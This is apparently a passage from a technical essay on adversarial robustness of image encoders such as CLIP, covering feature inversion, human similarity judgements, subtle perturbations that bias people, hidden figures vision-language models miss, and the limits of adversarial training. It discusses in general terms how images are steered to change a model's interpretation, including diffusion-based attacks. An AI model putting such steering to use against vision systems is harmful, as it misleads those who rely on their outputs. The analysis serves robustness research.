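The most striking evidence that robust encoders rely on visible features comes from feature inversion, which runs an encoder backwards. Croce and colleagues started from a noisy grey image x̂ and adjusted its pixels to match the embedding of a photograph x:

maximise cos(f(x̂), f(x)) over x̂

Croce and colleagues optimised an image to match a photograph's embedding, which has only 640 numbers. They gave the optimiser neither the photograph's pixels nor any information about what photographs normally look like. With ordinary CLIP, the result was noise that meant nothing to a person. With encoders fine-tuned by FARE or TeCoA at 4/255, it was a recognisable picture with roughly the right subject, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as text.

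Starting from a phrase instead of a photograph also worked, though the pictures were less realistic. Ordinary CLIP again produced mostly noise.

This is the same calculation as steering towards a target image, except that it starts from grey and has no limit on how much the pixels can change. An optimiser can match the target in ordinary CLIP with an image that looks like static, but with a robust encoder it produces a recognisable cat. Pushing a dog photograph far enough towards a cat's embedding in a robust encoder would therefore probably add visible cat features to the dog.

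That inference applies to large changes. Feature inversion doesn't limit pixel changes, so it provides little evidence about what changes of four levels can do, and attacks on robust encoders often still succeed with small changes. Even when the optimiser finds a recognisable picture, a meaningless one might have the same embedding. Different random starts gave somewhat different pictures, and some were mirror images of the original.

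If robust encoders really are closer to human vision, they should also judge similarity more as people do. Croce and colleagues tested this with two collections of human judgements, in which people chose which of two images was closer to a reference. NIGHTS contains synthetic pictures that differ in things like pose, colour and number of objects. BAPPS contains 64-by-64-pixel patches with various distortions. In the attacked columns, a perturbation of at most 4/255 alters the reference:

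| Encoder | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

Adversarial training improved agreement with people on both collections, even without an attack. This improvement is unusual, since such training normally lowers accuracy, and it supports the idea that the training shifts an encoder towards features that matter to people. Croce and colleagues also cite earlier findings that robust models, like people, rely more on shape than on texture. But on the small patches, the perturbation still reversed most of the correct judgements. The robust encoders are closer to human vision in judging poses and objects than in judging fine distortions.

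### Perturbations that influence people

The premise about people is harder to test, because someone looking at a vase will say "vase" even when a faint pattern has been added to the image. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues avoided this problem in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) by asking people a question they could not answer by recognizing the vase. Elsayed and Mozer describe the work for Google DeepMind in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (2024).

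The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers took a photograph, such as a vase of flowers, and made two altered versions. One perturbation moved a group of neural networks towards "cat", the other towards "truck".
2. Participants saw both versions side by side, for as long as they liked.
3. They had to say which picture was more cat-like. In other blocks of trials, the question was which was more truck-like.

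Neither picture looked like a cat, and participants typically felt they were choosing at random. If the perturbations had not affected them, they would have picked each picture half the time.

When perturbations were limited to 2 levels, the 389 participants chose the picture that matched the question on 52% of trials. This effect is tiny but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The bias grew as the limit rose to 16 levels, and averaged about 5 to 7 percentage points across all four limits. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the matching picture 85.3% of the time at 2 levels.

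Alternating the questions shows that participants weren't just picking the sharper or less damaged picture, because they would then have picked the same one for both questions. Two related experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, found a bias in the expected direction. One compared a perturbation with its mirror image, and the other compared a picture made more cat-like with one made less cat-like. In another experiment, 38 people who saw pictures only briefly made more errors when the pictures had perturbations of up to 32 levels than when the same perturbations were added upside down.

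This kind of evidence was already disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often anticipate how a machine would label an image made to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that the agreement between people and machines was weak, that people seemed to be guessing from superficial features such as colour, and that agreement fell to near chance under tighter controls. Many of the images in that dispute were obviously strange. Guessing from colour is less likely to explain agreement on two nearly identical photographs whose pixel values differ by a few levels.

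The premise about people is therefore false if it means that unnoticed changes have no effect. For practical purposes it is nearly true, because 52% is close to the 50% expected by chance and participants still recognised the original objects. A bias that small could matter only when a choice is already almost even, as it might be between two similar products.

The effect measured in people may understate how vulnerable a humanlike model would be. Nobody can compute gradients through a person, so every perturbation in these experiments was optimized on neural networks and then shown to people. A perturbation optimized for human vision might work much better. If a model processed images exactly as people do and its weights were public, PGD could search for such a perturbation directly.

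The overlap between people and networks seems to involve shape. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made with two types of network, at a strength of 16 levels. Participants more often chose the pictures perturbed using the type that relies more on shape. Its perturbations also contained more edges, often along the contours of the original objects, and people tended to prefer the picture with the stronger edges. This fits the evidence that features shared between models are often visible shapes, and weakly suggests that people share them too.

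### Figures that people see and models miss

Conversely, some features that people can see leave a model's interpretation unchanged. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 pictures with a hidden word or object, such as a park scene whose trees and shadows form a face. A person can find the figure by stepping back or squinting. The researchers used an image generator to arrange light and dark areas to follow the hidden shape, and set the strength of this effect high enough for people to see the figure but low enough to keep the scene natural.

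Eleven VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, found 0% to 5.4% of the figures when asked what was hidden in the pictures. Naming the answer in the question raised the best score only to 10.7%, and telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast barely helped. The same models recognised 91% to 100% when Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to 32 to 128 pixels. The researchers suggest that fine detail in the full-size picture obscures the large pattern.

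These models could therefore recognise the figures, but failed to detect them at full size. Hiding a face in a park scene this way changes what people see without changing the model's answer, which is the opposite of ordinary steering. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. A model with a software tool for resizing pictures could also find the figures easily, if it checked for hidden figures.

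### Changes outside the trained budget

Even a model perfectly robust at 4/255 could still be steered by larger changes that people don't notice. The FARE encoder failed at 8/255, and people in the viewing tests described earlier missed many of the pictures altered at that limit.

Raising the trained budget to match human vision would not work well, because h(p) varies across a picture. Suppose people notice grain at 3 levels in a clear sky and at 20 levels in grass. Training at 4 levels covers the sky but not the larger changes that go unnoticed in the grass. Training at 20 levels would cover both, but it would also teach the model to ignore a faint cloud that anyone can see. A budget that varied with h(p) would suit both regions, but setting it would require a reliable measure of what people notice.

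Adversarial training at 4/255 does not prepare a model for natural-looking edits such as relighting, which can change half a picture by 50 levels. Raising the training limit to 50 levels would not solve this, because a perturbation of that size can make any two areas that differ by up to 100 levels identical. It could erase most objects, and the picture would no longer contain the correct answer.

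*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared ordinary and robust CLIP on naturally difficult images in classification, segmentation and visual question answering. Robust CLIP did worse in most cases. Its lower ordinary accuracy may explain some of the deficit, but adversarial training clearly hadn't made it resistant to unusual images in general. Steering through a diffusion model also works fairly often despite adversarial training, as PSI did on BLIP-2 with an adversarially trained encoder.

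These edits also suggest that an image can change noticeably and still look natural. People can see that a room is darker or that a dog has a different coat and still find nothing wrong with the photograph. A model that saw exactly as people do might notice the same changes and describe the image differently. Steering it this way would make the picture less faithful to its source, but the picture could still look natural.
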